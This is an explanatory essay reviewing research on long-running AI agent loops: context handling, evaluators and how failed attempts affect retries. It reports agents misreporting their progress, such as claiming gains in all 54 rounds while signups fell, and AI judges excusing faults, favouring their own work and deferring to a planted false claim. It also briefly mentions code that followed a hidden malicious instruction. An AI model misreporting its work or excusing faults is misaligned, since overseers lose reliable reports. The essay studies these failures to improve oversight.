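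A loop that keeps one session going also needs a plan for when the session fails, which can happen because of a network error, a timeout or a full context window. Forage first tries to recover any usable work from disk. If that fails, it starts a replacement agent with a summary of what happened so far, much as a fresh-context loop would.

Xie limited sessions to eight rounds because the context grows with each round, and he judged that the quality of the work would decline if a session ran much longer. He calls this an engineering constraint and doesn't report at which round the decline begins. On the graphics-card task, Claude Opus 4.6 finished in four rounds every time, so it never reached the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working without notes from earlier runs, needed six to eight.

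The number of rounds is also a poor guide to how full the context is. On a hard mathematics problem, six of eighteen runs produced nothing because the Planner used up its context on reasoning before it wrote any code. Xie suggests summarising between rounds or breaking the reasoning into smaller pieces, either of which would give up some continuity.

His experiments don't show how much persistent sessions helped, because every run used them. They compare a stronger model with a weaker one, and runs with notes from earlier runs with runs without. The gain he measured came from notes saved in files. Without notes, Sonnet found an average of 93.1 per cent of the cards in seven rounds. With the notes that Opus had built up, new Sonnet sessions found 98.6 per cent in 4.5 rounds. There were only six runs of each kind, and each run's coverage was a percentage of its own estimate of the total. Even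 so, although the paper adopted persistent sessions, its best results are evidence for good handoffs.

### A record outside the context window

Forage needs its limit because everything in a session has to fit in the context window. Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers, keeps the session separate from the context window. The harness writes every event to a permanent log, and compaction shortens only the text that the model receives. The agent can still fetch any part of the original log, such as the events just before a particular action. Anthropic chose this design because it is hard to know which tokens later turns will need, so permanently discarding some can cause a failure. Ji follows the same rule on a smaller scale in Manus, which may drop a web page's content from the context only if it keeps the address.

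Martin illustrates the benefit with a case where the summary records only that the tests ran, but the log still contains the failed test's name and output. In the date example, the log would still contain the line about 15 January after a summary had dropped it. The agent can therefore recover what the summary lost, which answers much of Huntley's objection to compaction. But it will check the log only if it has a reason to, and a summary that lists the time-zone setup as the cause doesn't give it one.

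A permanent log would be just as useful to an agent that starts each round with an empty context, because memory can continue without an unbroken conversation. The design of the agent in Brady's *Springdrift* (2026) shows this. Brady argues that agents which discard or heavily compress their context after each session are unsuited to work lasting weeks or months. His agent ran for 23 days and kept track of its work across e-mail and web conversations. For every cycle, the harness assembled a new account of the agent's state from stored records, by default in about 2,000 tokens. Brady calls his evidence anecdotal, since it comes from one agent with one operator.

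## The case that outside checks matter more than memory

A transcript, a notes file and a permanent log all contain the agent's own account of its work. Supporters of a third view think loops go wrong mainly by treating this account as proof of progress. An agent that can declare its own task finished will sometimes do so wrongly, whether its context is full or empty. These supporters therefore care less about what the next round inherits than about who evaluates the previous round and what that evaluator can see.

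Park and Choi (2026) make this case most directly in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* They describe a loop that ran a consumer web service for about six weeks and judged its own rounds by whether they had produced a new analysis. It accepted all 57 rounds it evaluated, while signups, payments and web traffic stayed flat or at zero. Some of the agent's analyses identified the stagnation, but these counted as new analyses, so those rounds passed too. When an outside program began checking the real figures, the next few rounds switched from analysing to releasing changes. A single deployment can't show that the outside check caused the switch, and Park and Choi offer the case only as the motivation for an experiment.

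### A signup page with a hidden score

In the experiment, an agent had to get more visitors to sign up for a small web app. It could edit the landing page, the signup steps and the marketing copy. A simulator then counted how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors signed up. It converted a weighted sum of four features into a probability of signing up: a clear signup button, page size, number of steps and copy length. The random numbers stayed the same throughout a run, so the count could change only if the page did.

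The agent couldn't see the simulator, which ran in a separate container on a separate network. Before every run, Park and Choi confirmed that the agent couldn't fetch a secret string from the simulator's machine. They also searched the agent's output for that string after every round and never found it.

The experiment compared three evaluators. The first relied on the agent's own report and accepted any round in which the agent edited a file and explained why the edit would help. The second was a stronger model that read the complete files, the latest changes, the agent's summary and its own past verdicts. It had instructions to demand evidence, reject by default and watch for decorative edits that make a page heavier. The third accepted a change only if simulated signups rose. After a rejection, the harness restored the last accepted version. The experiment included three six-round runs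 with each evaluator.

| Evaluator | Rounds accepted, of 6 | Accepted rounds with no real gain | Best signup count | Final signup count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model reading the work | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated signups | 2.7 | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

These are averages over three runs, which started from an average of 33.3 signups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but signups stayed level or fell in 56 per cent of them. An evaluator that relies on these claims will accept everything, as the first one did.

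In one run, the agent removed two unnecessary steps, rewrote the landing page around a clear button and dropped a verification step, which raised signups from 33 to 104. It then followed standard marketing advice by adding praise from other users, an e-mail box and a named testimonial, which together reduced signups to 91. On average, the self-judging loop ended 19 per cent below its best result.

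The stronger model did better, but 44 per cent of the changes it accepted lowered signups. It approved a styled banner with a list of benefits as a clean improvement, and signups fell by 23. It also rejected 37.5 per cent of the changes that would have helped, so making it stricter wouldn't have solved the problem. The model could work out the page's size and word count from the files, but not how visitors would respond.

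Park and Choi also ran a version in which the agent saw only whether the third evaluator had accepted its change, not the signup figures. The final count averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full figures. In the main experiment, 56 per cent of the agent's proposals failed to help under every evaluator. Measuring real outcomes therefore protected the page from bad changes, but the agent didn't learn to propose fewer of them, at least within six rounds.

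### The same judge with a visible specification

If the stronger model failed because it couldn't see the relevant facts, it should succeed when it can see them. Park and Choi tested this with a second task, in which the page had to meet five requirements: a form, an e-mail field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of copy. Anyone reading the files could check all five. The stronger model now accepted every change that met another requirement and rejected every one that didn't. Half the rounds that the self-judging loop accepted still achieved nothing, because its evaluator never compared the agent's claims with the list.

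This result narrows the claim. Many jobs that developers give to overnight loops, such as moving tests from one tool to another, look more like the second task than the first, so a model that reads the work carefully may be a good enough evaluator for them. The date test is even easier to evaluate because the loop can run it.

### What the pilot leaves open

Park and Choi call their paper a preliminary draft, and the 44 per cent is only four changes out of nine. They used one agent model and one open-ended task. They also wrote the simulator and chose its weights, and other weights could have made testimonials help. But they cite experiments on real websites in which, by some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas that experts thought plausible had no effect or did harm. Those experiments support the direction of the result, though not its size.

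Park and Choi also changed their definition of failure. Their draft plan counted an accepted round as a failure only if signups stayed exactly the same. Under that rule, all three evaluators would have had zero failures, because every useless change they accepted lowered signups. Counting losses as failures is clearly more sensible, and the paper discloses the change and reports both results, but Park and Choi hadn't formally frozen the plan before taking their measurements.

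A more serious limit for the argument about loops is that the pilot varied only the evaluator. No run compared a fresh context with a continuing session, so although the pilot is good evidence that the evaluator matters, it can't show that the evaluator matters more than memory.

### An evaluator that excused the faults it found

Unlike the judge in the pilot, the evaluator in Anthropic's application-building harness had the information it needed, but it still approved bad work. In early runs, the engineer saw it find real problems and then explain them away as minor. It also tested superficially and missed bugs that showed up only in unusual cases.

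According to the engineer, agents grading their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a person would find it mediocre. A separate evaluator is also a language model, and it too tends to be generous to model-written work. But the engineer found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

The engineer tuned the evaluator by hand, reading its logs for verdicts that a person would have disagreed with and rewriting the prompt to prevent them. The evaluator also graded each stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and the stage failed if any score fell below a fixed threshold. That rule leaves less room for excusing a fault, because a good design score can't make up for a broken feature.

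The tuned evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. Anthropic gives no error rates from before or after the tuning, so we can't tell how much stricter it became. The evaluator's standards also came from a person who had compared its judgement with their own, so an unattended loop that uses it depends on that earlier human review.

### A fresh evaluator of the same model

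A developer might hope to avoid most of this work by asking the same model to judge the result in a new session. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested part of that idea in *Self-Attribution Bias* by asking ten models to rate code either in the conversation where they had written it or in a new conversation where a user presented it.

In the test where the researchers knew which code worked, they measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one (AUROC). It was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated the code one turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one response. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the project if it judged the code in the original conversation rather than a new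 one.

Khullar and colleagues found that models were more lenient toward code when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. This finding counts against the self-audit in Codex's goal mode and fits Cognition's experience with its review agent. But the study used short, simple exchanges and didn't test long agent sessions or compaction.

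*Cross-Context Review* (2026) found a smaller effect in the same direction when it compared reviews in the session that produced the work with reviews in a new one. Its follow-up, *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), reports an F1 score of 28.6 per cent for the new session and 24.6 per cent for the original. F1 combines the share of real errors that a review finds with the share of its findings that are real, so both kinds of review did poorly. Reviewing twice in the original session didn't help. With two reviews, 21.0 per cent of the findings were real, compared with 26.2 per cent with one. The follow-up also found that one separate review was better than several.

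A new session still uses the same model, and Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a model can favour its own work even in a new session. They had twelve models judge whether programs met the requirements of 5,685 software tests. For each model, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8. GPT-5 judged 97 per cent of the tests correctly, so its ratio compares two small error rates and makes the problem look worse than it is. On a different benchmark, a majority vote among models from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

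Some apparent favouritism may arise because a model that got a question wrong is also bad at recognising wrong answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, checked this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. About half the earlier findings of self-preference were no longer statistically significant. Most of the models they tested were older and smaller than those developers now run overnight.

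The distinction matters for research on bias but much less for a loop. If the evaluator in the date example is the same model as the agent, it may approve the time-zone diagnosis because it favours its own work, or because it also associates dates that are one day early with time zones. The wrong diagnosis gets through in either case. A different model is less likely to share the mistake, and running the test doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

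Self-preference also seems to matter most for close or subjective decisions. *AgentLens* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of runs, with each pair containing one run by an agent using each model. Both judges preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, but each leaned towards its own model in borderline cases. Half of the bias came from scores for "pleasantness", where 11 verdicts changed in favour of the judge's own model and none changed the other way.

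### One false sentence in the evaluator's prompt

An evaluator that can run tests and query databases should be harder to mislead. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models tools like these and asked them to judge completed agent tasks. They then repeated the judgements with one added sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a verdict, which was always the opposite of the model's first verdict.

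The false sentence led a judge to reverse up to 40 per cent of its correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, as it had without the sentence, but still failed the work. In 67 to 75 per cent of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. Anthropic's evaluator had also dismissed its own findings, though it had no expert to defer to.

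This is a problem for loops because evaluators often read the agent's notes. The agent wrote flatly in NOTES.md that the parser is fine, and Brown and colleagues found that confident claims of fact swayed the judge far more than requests to check something. An agent's notes would probably do less harm than a supposed expert's verdict, since the effect was weaker for less authoritative sources. Even so, an evaluator of the date repair should see the code and test results before the agent's explanation, if it needs the explanation at all.

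A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18 to 5 per cent. It also cut corrections of wrong verdicts from 30 to 12 per cent, so the warning is worth adding only if the earlier reviews are usually wrong.

### What a person adds

A person can bring in facts from outside the loop and decide that the goal was a mistake. But overnight loops produce more work than people can check. Lulla and colleagues collected accounts from developers whose loops proposed more code changes than their teams could review. Tired reviewers then approve changes without reading them carefully, while the automated reports still show success. One developer argued that loops stay in use only where someone is already paid to review their output.

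Some builders therefore use human attention sparingly. Cobus Greyling, who maintains a public collection of loop designs, has each loop only report what it finds at first, and lets it run unattended once its evaluator has proved reliable. Other rules list actions that always need a person's approval, or conditions under which the loop must stop and ask. Asking a person works only if the loop can handle a long wait. If a question comes up overnight, the loop should save it and then end or move to another task, instead of hanging as some of Wojcik's did.

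A cap on rounds limits how much a bad loop can waste. One loop that repaired failing builds used roughly eight million tokens in 48 hours. But a cap doesn't detect a wrong diagnosis, so with a limit of ten rounds, the date loop might use all ten on time zones. Caps are also easier to write than good evaluators, which may be why they are more common. Lulla and colleagues recorded a spending or turn limit in 101 of the 256 repositories they inspected for loops, and a verifier in 76.

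Stall detection uses more information because it compares results between rounds. In the date example, a short script could save the output of each test run and stop the loop if the result was still 30 January after three rounds. The script wouldn't need any parser-specific logic. In the morning, the programmer would find three failed repairs and wouldn't have paid for the remaining rounds.

Park and Choi recommend a stricter version for loops that run a business. The evaluator counts the days since the real figures last changed. Past a threshold, a round that produces only analysis no longer qualifies as progress. The agent must release something meant to attract users, improve the product in a way that holds up with outside users, or pass the decision to a person. They took this rule from the web service and didn't test it in their experiment. They also warn that it can block useful work,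 since some repairs make things worse before they improve, and tidying code may leave every measurement unchanged.

### Goals that no cheap check can measure

The third view is weakest when nobody can measure the real goal quickly. In one round of Park and Choi's experiment, the agent removed the step that verified a visitor's e-mail address, and simulated signups rose by seven. The stronger model rejected the change because it would inflate the number of unverified accounts. The experiment scored the rejection as a mistake, but the owner of a real service might well have rejected the change too. An outside check measures only what its author chose to count, and a loop that relies on it alone will optimize that number even when doing so harms something else.

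The simulator was also unrealistically fast and exact. Suppose a real page has 1,000 visitors a day and 50 of them sign up. Chance alone will often move the daily total up or down by seven or more. If a change really adds five signups a day, the owner would need about 16 days of data for each version before the difference reached two standard errors. A loop that runs a round every hour can't wait that long. If it accepts every daily rise and rejects every daily fall, it will often keep bad changes and discard good ones.

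Matters of taste have no such measurement. When Anthropic's engineer wanted better-looking websites, the evaluator scored them for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, with more weight on the first two. The engineer calibrated it with examples that had detailed scores. Over 5 to 15 rounds, the scores generally rose before levelling off, and the designs grew more ambitious. But the loop was optimising for scores that captured only some of the engineer's taste, and the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. Telling the agents that the best designs were "museum quality" also made the websites look more alike.

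The third view's advice is easiest to follow for tasks with good tests, where a loop is already less likely to misjudge its own work. For open-ended goals, a developer often has to use another model as the evaluator, and *AgentLens* found the most self-preference in subjective judgements. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted scores by up to ten points on a medical benchmark with subjective criteria. Open-ended work therefore needs a person at some point, even if only to compare a sample of the evaluator's verdicts with their own.

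A perfect check isn't enough either. The date loop had one from the start, as long as the agent couldn't edit the test, but the agent could still have spent the whole night on time zones. A check stops the loop from accepting a wrong repair, but it doesn't lead the agent to the parser. Whether the agent ever looks there depends partly on how its failed attempts affect the next one.

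## Whether failed attempts in the context pull later ones towards the same error

Supporters of fresh contexts expect a failed attempt to make the next one worse, while Ji expects it to help. Over a whole night, even a modest effect either way matters a lot. Suppose the first round has a 30 per cent chance of repairing the date parser. The table compares three loops. Each failure multiplies the next round's chance by 0.7 in the first loop, leaves it unchanged in the second, and multiplies it by 1.2 in the third.

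| Effect of each failure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Success within five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance × 0.7 | 30% | 21% | 15% | 10% | 7% | 61% |
| No change | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 83% |
| Chance × 1.2 | 30% | 36% | 43% | 52% | 62% | 95% |

The first loop fails on about 40% of nights and the third on about 5%. The agent should start again with an empty context if the real multiplier is below 1 and keep the transcript if it is above 1. These multipliers are invented, but researchers have found real effects both below and above 1.

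### Wrong drafts in front of reasoning models

The most direct evidence for a multiplier below 1 comes from *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 11 models problems either alone or with one or two wrong draft solutions in the context. The prompt told the models to check each draft before solving the problem. The eight tasks were four mathematics contests, two sets of science and general-knowledge questions, a test of reasoning about short programs, and a number puzzle. Models that saw a failed attempt tended to repeat errors of similar structure, which the researchers call "contextual drag".

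These are some of the results on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |

For one wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B's multiplier is about 0.34 and GPT-5's is 0.99. GPT-5's loss is one answer out of 160 (ten problems with 16 attempts at each). It isn't immune, though, since its score on the 2025 contest fell from 87.5 to 81.7 per cent. The second draft hurt Qwen3-32B further but not GPT-OSS-20B, which suggests that using the same multiplier for every draft is too simple.

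Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and the Gemini models only on mathematics because of the cost, so this experiment doesn't show how those models handle a wrong draft about code. Among the open models, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 89.2 to 81.0 per cent on the program-reasoning test, and Qwen3-32B fell from 75.8 to 54.9. Those questions involve reading short programs, which is quite different from repairing a project with a test suite to run.

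The researchers kept only problems that the best open models sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong, which probably makes the drag look larger than it would be on an average problem. But a loop retries only tasks it has already failed, so the selection suits the question fairly well. The drafts match a real session less well, because they came from the three best open models on each task, so most of the models were reading another model's mistake. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge code more leniently when it appears in their own earlier turns, so the drag could be stronger in a real session.

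### How close the new answer stays to the old one

A lower score could mean that the model made a new mistake rather than repeating the draft's. Cheng and colleagues checked for repeated mistakes with the Game of 24, in which the player combines four whole numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals 24.

Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8, the target is 24, and the wrong draft is (7 − 4) × 8 + 8, which equals 32. A model might change the plus sign to a minus and get 16, still not 24. A correct answer, 4 × (7 − 8 ÷ 8), needs a different structure. Each expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where the branches meet. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other. Swapping the plus for a minus is one change, while getting from the draft to the correct answer takes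 several.

The researchers measured how far models' answers were from each wrong draft, both when the models had seen the draft and when they hadn't. For every model shown, the answers were closer to the draft when the model had seen it. Staying close can make sense when a draft needs only a small correction, but accuracy also fell sharply on this puzzle, from 78.3 to 41.6 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. The models kept trying versions of an idea that didn't lead to 24, much as the agent in the date example might keep adjusting time zones.

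### Labels that a draft is wrong

Drag may persist even in a loop with a good evaluator, where the agent learns from a failing test that its attempt was wrong. Cheng and colleagues told the models that the draft was incorrect and warned them not to copy it, but accuracy still dropped substantially on every task they show except the general-knowledge questions. The answers to the Game of 24 also stayed closer to the draft than answers written without it.

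In runs where the model itself had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B, however, reached only 28.5 per cent on the AIME 2024 problems, against 51.9 without a draft. So a model can correctly judge that an attempt failed and still follow it, though this depends on the model. A loop's test output, such as "Expected 31 January, got 30 January", also gives the agent more to reason about than a bare label does. The experiment did not include feedback of this kind.

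Drag can also accumulate over repeated revisions. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own latest answer, its accuracy declined gradually, whereas majority voting among independent answers improved it. The revising model had no outside check, so it could replace a right answer with a wrong one. A loop that stops when the tests pass would keep the right answer, and drag would come only from the failed attempts before it.

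### Partial remedies for drag

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning up the draft before the model used it. In one, the model revised the draft. In the other, the model wrote a general strategy without the draft, then used the strategy to pick out the draft's correct and useful steps. On the science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.0 per cent with no draft and 16.9 per cent with a wrong one. Revising the wrong draft raised the score to 33.3 per cent, and filtering it raised the score to 43.7 per cent.

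Filtering the draft sometimes worked better than starting without one. Nemotron-32B scored 92.0 per cent on one mathematics contest with a filtered draft and 80.4 per cent without a draft. This is good evidence that a failed attempt contains something useful if the agent can separate it from the mistake. However, both methods at least double the computation, and neither worked everywhere, because the model cleaning the draft can misjudge which steps are sound.

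The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error in a draft. When the model was given one wrong draft, this training raised its score on the AIME 2024 problems from 17.5 to 40.6 per cent, but raised its score on the 2025 problems by only two points. It also made the model worse at using correct drafts. Loop designers face a similar trade-off, because an agent that distrusts everything it inherits will also discard good work.

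### Long histories and wrong histories

A session that keeps failing accumulates both text and mistakes, and either could be the reason its output gets worse. Compaction would reduce the length, but if the summary repeats the mistakes, they could still affect later attempts.

Context length does some harm by itself. *Cross-Context Review* summarises earlier work which found that models make the least use of material in the middle of a long context. It also cites work on 18 models which found that performance falls, often unevenly, as the input grows. *ContextGuard* (2026) reports that accuracy generally fell as contexts got longer, although the longer tasks may also have been harder. Asking a model to revise its answer once helped slightly in shorter contexts but failed badly in contexts above 32,000 tokens. These results agree with Pocock's claim that a full context is worse than a short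 one, but they don't support a fixed threshold at 40 per cent.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of context length from the effect of earlier errors. They gave each model a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to numbers. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 after a completely correct history, the drop is due to length, and if it falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the additional drop is due to the errors.

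Both effects showed up. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, so length hardly affected them at that range. They still got worse when the history contained more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and making the models bigger didn't remove it. They also report it in more realistic agent tests, including one that simulates online shopping.

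But Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The models had been trained with rewards for success, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contains. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn independently.

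This is hard to reconcile with *Contextual Drag*, where Qwen3-32B reasoned at length and still lost over 23 points on the AIME 2024 problems. The contents of the two histories may explain the difference. In the adding task, the history contained only totals, and the models didn't refer back to them in their written reasoning. The drafts in *Contextual Drag* contained whole solutions that a model could follow. If this explanation is right, the agent's sentence about time zones is more dangerous to later rounds than a log full of failed tests.

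A third reason long runs fail more often is that they give the agent more chances to make a mistake. If every step has the same chance *p* of being right and the agent never corrects a mistake, the chance of a faultless run of *t* steps is *pᵗ*. At 99 per cent per step, that chance drops below half at step 69. An agent can therefore fail late in a session even if its context has not made it less reliable.

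### Removing the model's earlier replies

Conversations between people and models offer a less artificial test. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared giving 15 models all their instructions at once with revealing them over several turns. Performance dropped when the instructions were spread out, by an average of 39 per cent according to the abstract or 35 per cent according to a figure caption. Once a model went wrong, it tended not to recover. However, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misunderstood what users wanted rather than lacked the ability to do the work. An overnight loop receives its whole task in the first prompt, so it should avoid much of this drop.

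Li, Li and colleagues (*What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, 2026) used the same kind of conversation to measure how much a model's own replies contribute. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply by the model with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. This raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100.

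Removing the replies also shortens the context, so the researchers ran a second version on a smaller set of 264 conversations. They repeated "Acknowledged" until the filler had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 6.8 points, almost the same as the 6.9 points from the short replacement. This suggests that the content of the replies, rather than their length, did the harm in these conversations. The conversations were fairly short, so length could still do harm in a session that runs all night.

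The average gain was small, but the effect varied widely by task and model. Removing the replies raised scores by 22.3 points on tasks that required calling software functions, but lowered them by 13.3 points on coding tasks. It also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average by 14.9 points. The coding result counts against fresh contexts, since most loops write code. But the experiment also deleted any code in the earlier replies, which a shell loop would have kept on disk, so it exaggerates what an agent loses by starting with an empty conversation.

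Li and colleagues next removed one reply at a time from 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7 per cent of the conversations, there was at least one reply whose removal improved the result. Of all the removals, 31.5 per cent improved the result, 57.6 per cent made no difference and 10.8 per cent made it worse. Recent replies weren't consistently more harmful than old ones, so a harness can't identify the harmful ones by age. Some of the changes were also due to chance. When the researchers repeated 60 of the removals with the largest effects twice more, only 43 changed the result in the same direction every time.

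A summary may be a reasonable compromise between keeping the full history and starting fresh. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) replaced each earlier reply in real chats with a one-sentence summary, which cut the context to about an eighth of its size. GPT-5 judged the resulting answers to be often as good as those written with the full history, and sometimes better. Deleting the whole conversation made the answers much worse.

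In one example, a user asked for code that grouped data by one method and later asked for a different method. With its old reply in the context, the model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting that didn't belong in the new code. It wrote the code correctly without that reply. But over a third of the requests in these chats made sense by themselves, so earlier replies often weren't needed. The rounds of a loop, by contrast, all concern the same task, and a one-sentence summary of round one could easily be the wrong diagnosis.

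### Mistakes that nobody corrects

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven small open models. In one set-up, the context contained a problem and the model's wrong answer to it, and the user then repeated the request without saying that anything was wrong. The three commercial models did 38 per cent worse on geometry problems and 40 per cent worse on code than without the wrong answer in the context.

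For code, Nam and colleagues selected 50 problems that each model had failed on its first attempt, and compared retries that could see failed code with retries that couldn't. This is close to comparing a persistent session with a shell loop, except that the retries had no test results. The persistent session is an even closer match if it uses the stop-hook plugin and the agent doesn't run the tests itself, because the agent then gets the same prompt again with no information about what is wrong.

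The missing feedback also limits the result, because a model may reasonably take a repeated request as a sign that the user wants the answer developed further. Nam and colleagues didn't repeat the *Contextual Drag* experiment, in which the prompt told the models to check the draft, but they found that small open models' performance fell by at least another 14 per cent when the context held five copies of a mistake instead of one. Even a correct solution in the context made models less likely to try other approaches. Training on conversations with deliberately inserted errors made small models much more robust, so a newer model's multiplier may depend heavily on how its developer trained it.

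### What an agent can learn from a failure

A failed attempt has to rule something out to help later ones. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) presents a theory in which ruling out one complete attempt barely narrows the search, because countless similar attempts remain, while ruling out the first wrong step removes everything that could follow from it. Whether keeping a failure helps therefore depends on whether the model can work out where it went wrong.

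Suppose the agent in the date example chooses at random from twenty possible repairs, of which fifteen change the time-zone setup and five change the parser. It has a 25 per cent chance of choosing the parser. If its first time-zone edit fails and it rules out only that edit, the chance rises to 5 in 19, or about 26 per cent. If it concludes that time zones aren't the cause, it will certainly choose the parser next. It could draw that conclusion from the line about 15 January or from the fact that its edit changed nothing. A persistent session retains both pieces of evidence, but they help only if the agent uses them.

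Some models become more likely to repeat a failed action once it is in their context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely six small models were to write a particular wrong tool call before and after the call and its error message appeared in the context. When the models chose among four fixed options, the average probability of the wrong call rose from 6 per cent before the failure to 54 per cent afterwards.

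To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. Most of the increase remained, and he attributes 83 per cent of the effect to the failed call's wording being available to copy. Adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't help, but replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect. The largest model tested had only 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models developers run overnight, and the copying weakened as models got bigger. Gumaan calculated a size at which the effect would reach zero but warned readers not to trust it, because the estimate ranged from 20 to 79 billion parameters depending on which model he left out.

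There is also evidence that failures can help. *ReAPO* (2026), a paper about training models to retry, compared independent attempts at AIME 2025 problems with pairs in which the second attempt could use the first and an automatic checker's verdict. With a budget of very few attempts, the independent ones did slightly better. With a large budget, the pairs matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts using about 1.7 times fewer. An overnight loop capped at ten or fifty rounds is closer to the small budget, and the model tested had only 1.7 billion parameters.

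Which approach works better can also depend on the task. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) compared improving one solution step by step with making separate attempts in parallel, giving both the same starting point and number of tokens. Step-by-step improvement usually won at finding short routes between cities, while parallel attempts won at packing circles into a space. The best step-by-step method also varied by model. In every comparison of variety, the step-by-step runs produced fewer different ideas. That matters little when the first idea is roughly right, but the first idea in the date example is wrong.

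### Gemini's search for tea

In the *Pokémon* case that Breunig retells, Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for hours for tea that its version of the game didn't contain. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the harness for its *Pokémon* agent, although it names the game as *Pokémon Blue* and Breunig names the companion game, *Pokémon Red*. Every 100 turns, the harness replaced the record of actions with a summary, which stayed in the context. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same context and tried to point out hallucinations and other mistakes.

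The agent therefore didn't have a single transcript that kept growing. If it searched for tea under this harness, the false belief must have lasted through many rounds of clearing or come back after them. The summaries could have preserved it, and the model's training could have reintroduced it. The second copy of Gemini had the same training and read the same context, so it wasn't well placed to notice the error. Failed attempts in the context may have contributed, but we can't tell from this case how much.

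### Why fresh attempts aren't independent

Fresh attempts by one model at one task aren't fully independent, so the 83 per cent in the opening calculation is too high. This also makes the pull of earlier failures hard to measure from success rates alone.

In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) models the first attempt as having a chance of success *p₀* and every later attempt as having a lower chance, *p₁*, because the failed work is still in the context. The chance of succeeding within *K* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p₀*)(1 − *p₁*)^(*K* − 1). He applied this to a coding agent that solved 76.1 per cent of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2 per cent within three. Independent attempts would have reached 98.6 per cent. Yang attributes the gap to the failed work in the context and calculates that *p₁* was 11.3 per cent.

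The close fit is very weak evidence, because Yang chose the value of his one unknown to match the one remaining figure. He also reports an agent that started every attempt afresh. It solved 33.2 per cent of tasks on the first attempt and 49.5 per cent within five, but would have solved 86.7 per cent within five if the attempts had been independent. This gap is more than twice as large as the first, even though no failed attempt was in the context. Yang accepts that differences in task difficulty explain the second gap, but they could explain the first one too. His advice to always clear the context follows from his assumption that a failure lowers the chance of success, so it isn't evidence for that assumption.

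Suppose an agent has a hundred bugs to fix. On each attempt it has a 60 per cent chance of fixing any of the first fifty, and no chance of fixing the others. One attempt at each bug fixes 30 on average, an apparent success rate of 30 per cent. Five fresh attempts at each fix about 49 bugs, not the 83 you would expect if every bug had a 30 per cent chance per attempt. If the date fault is among the second fifty, no number of fresh attempts will fix it.

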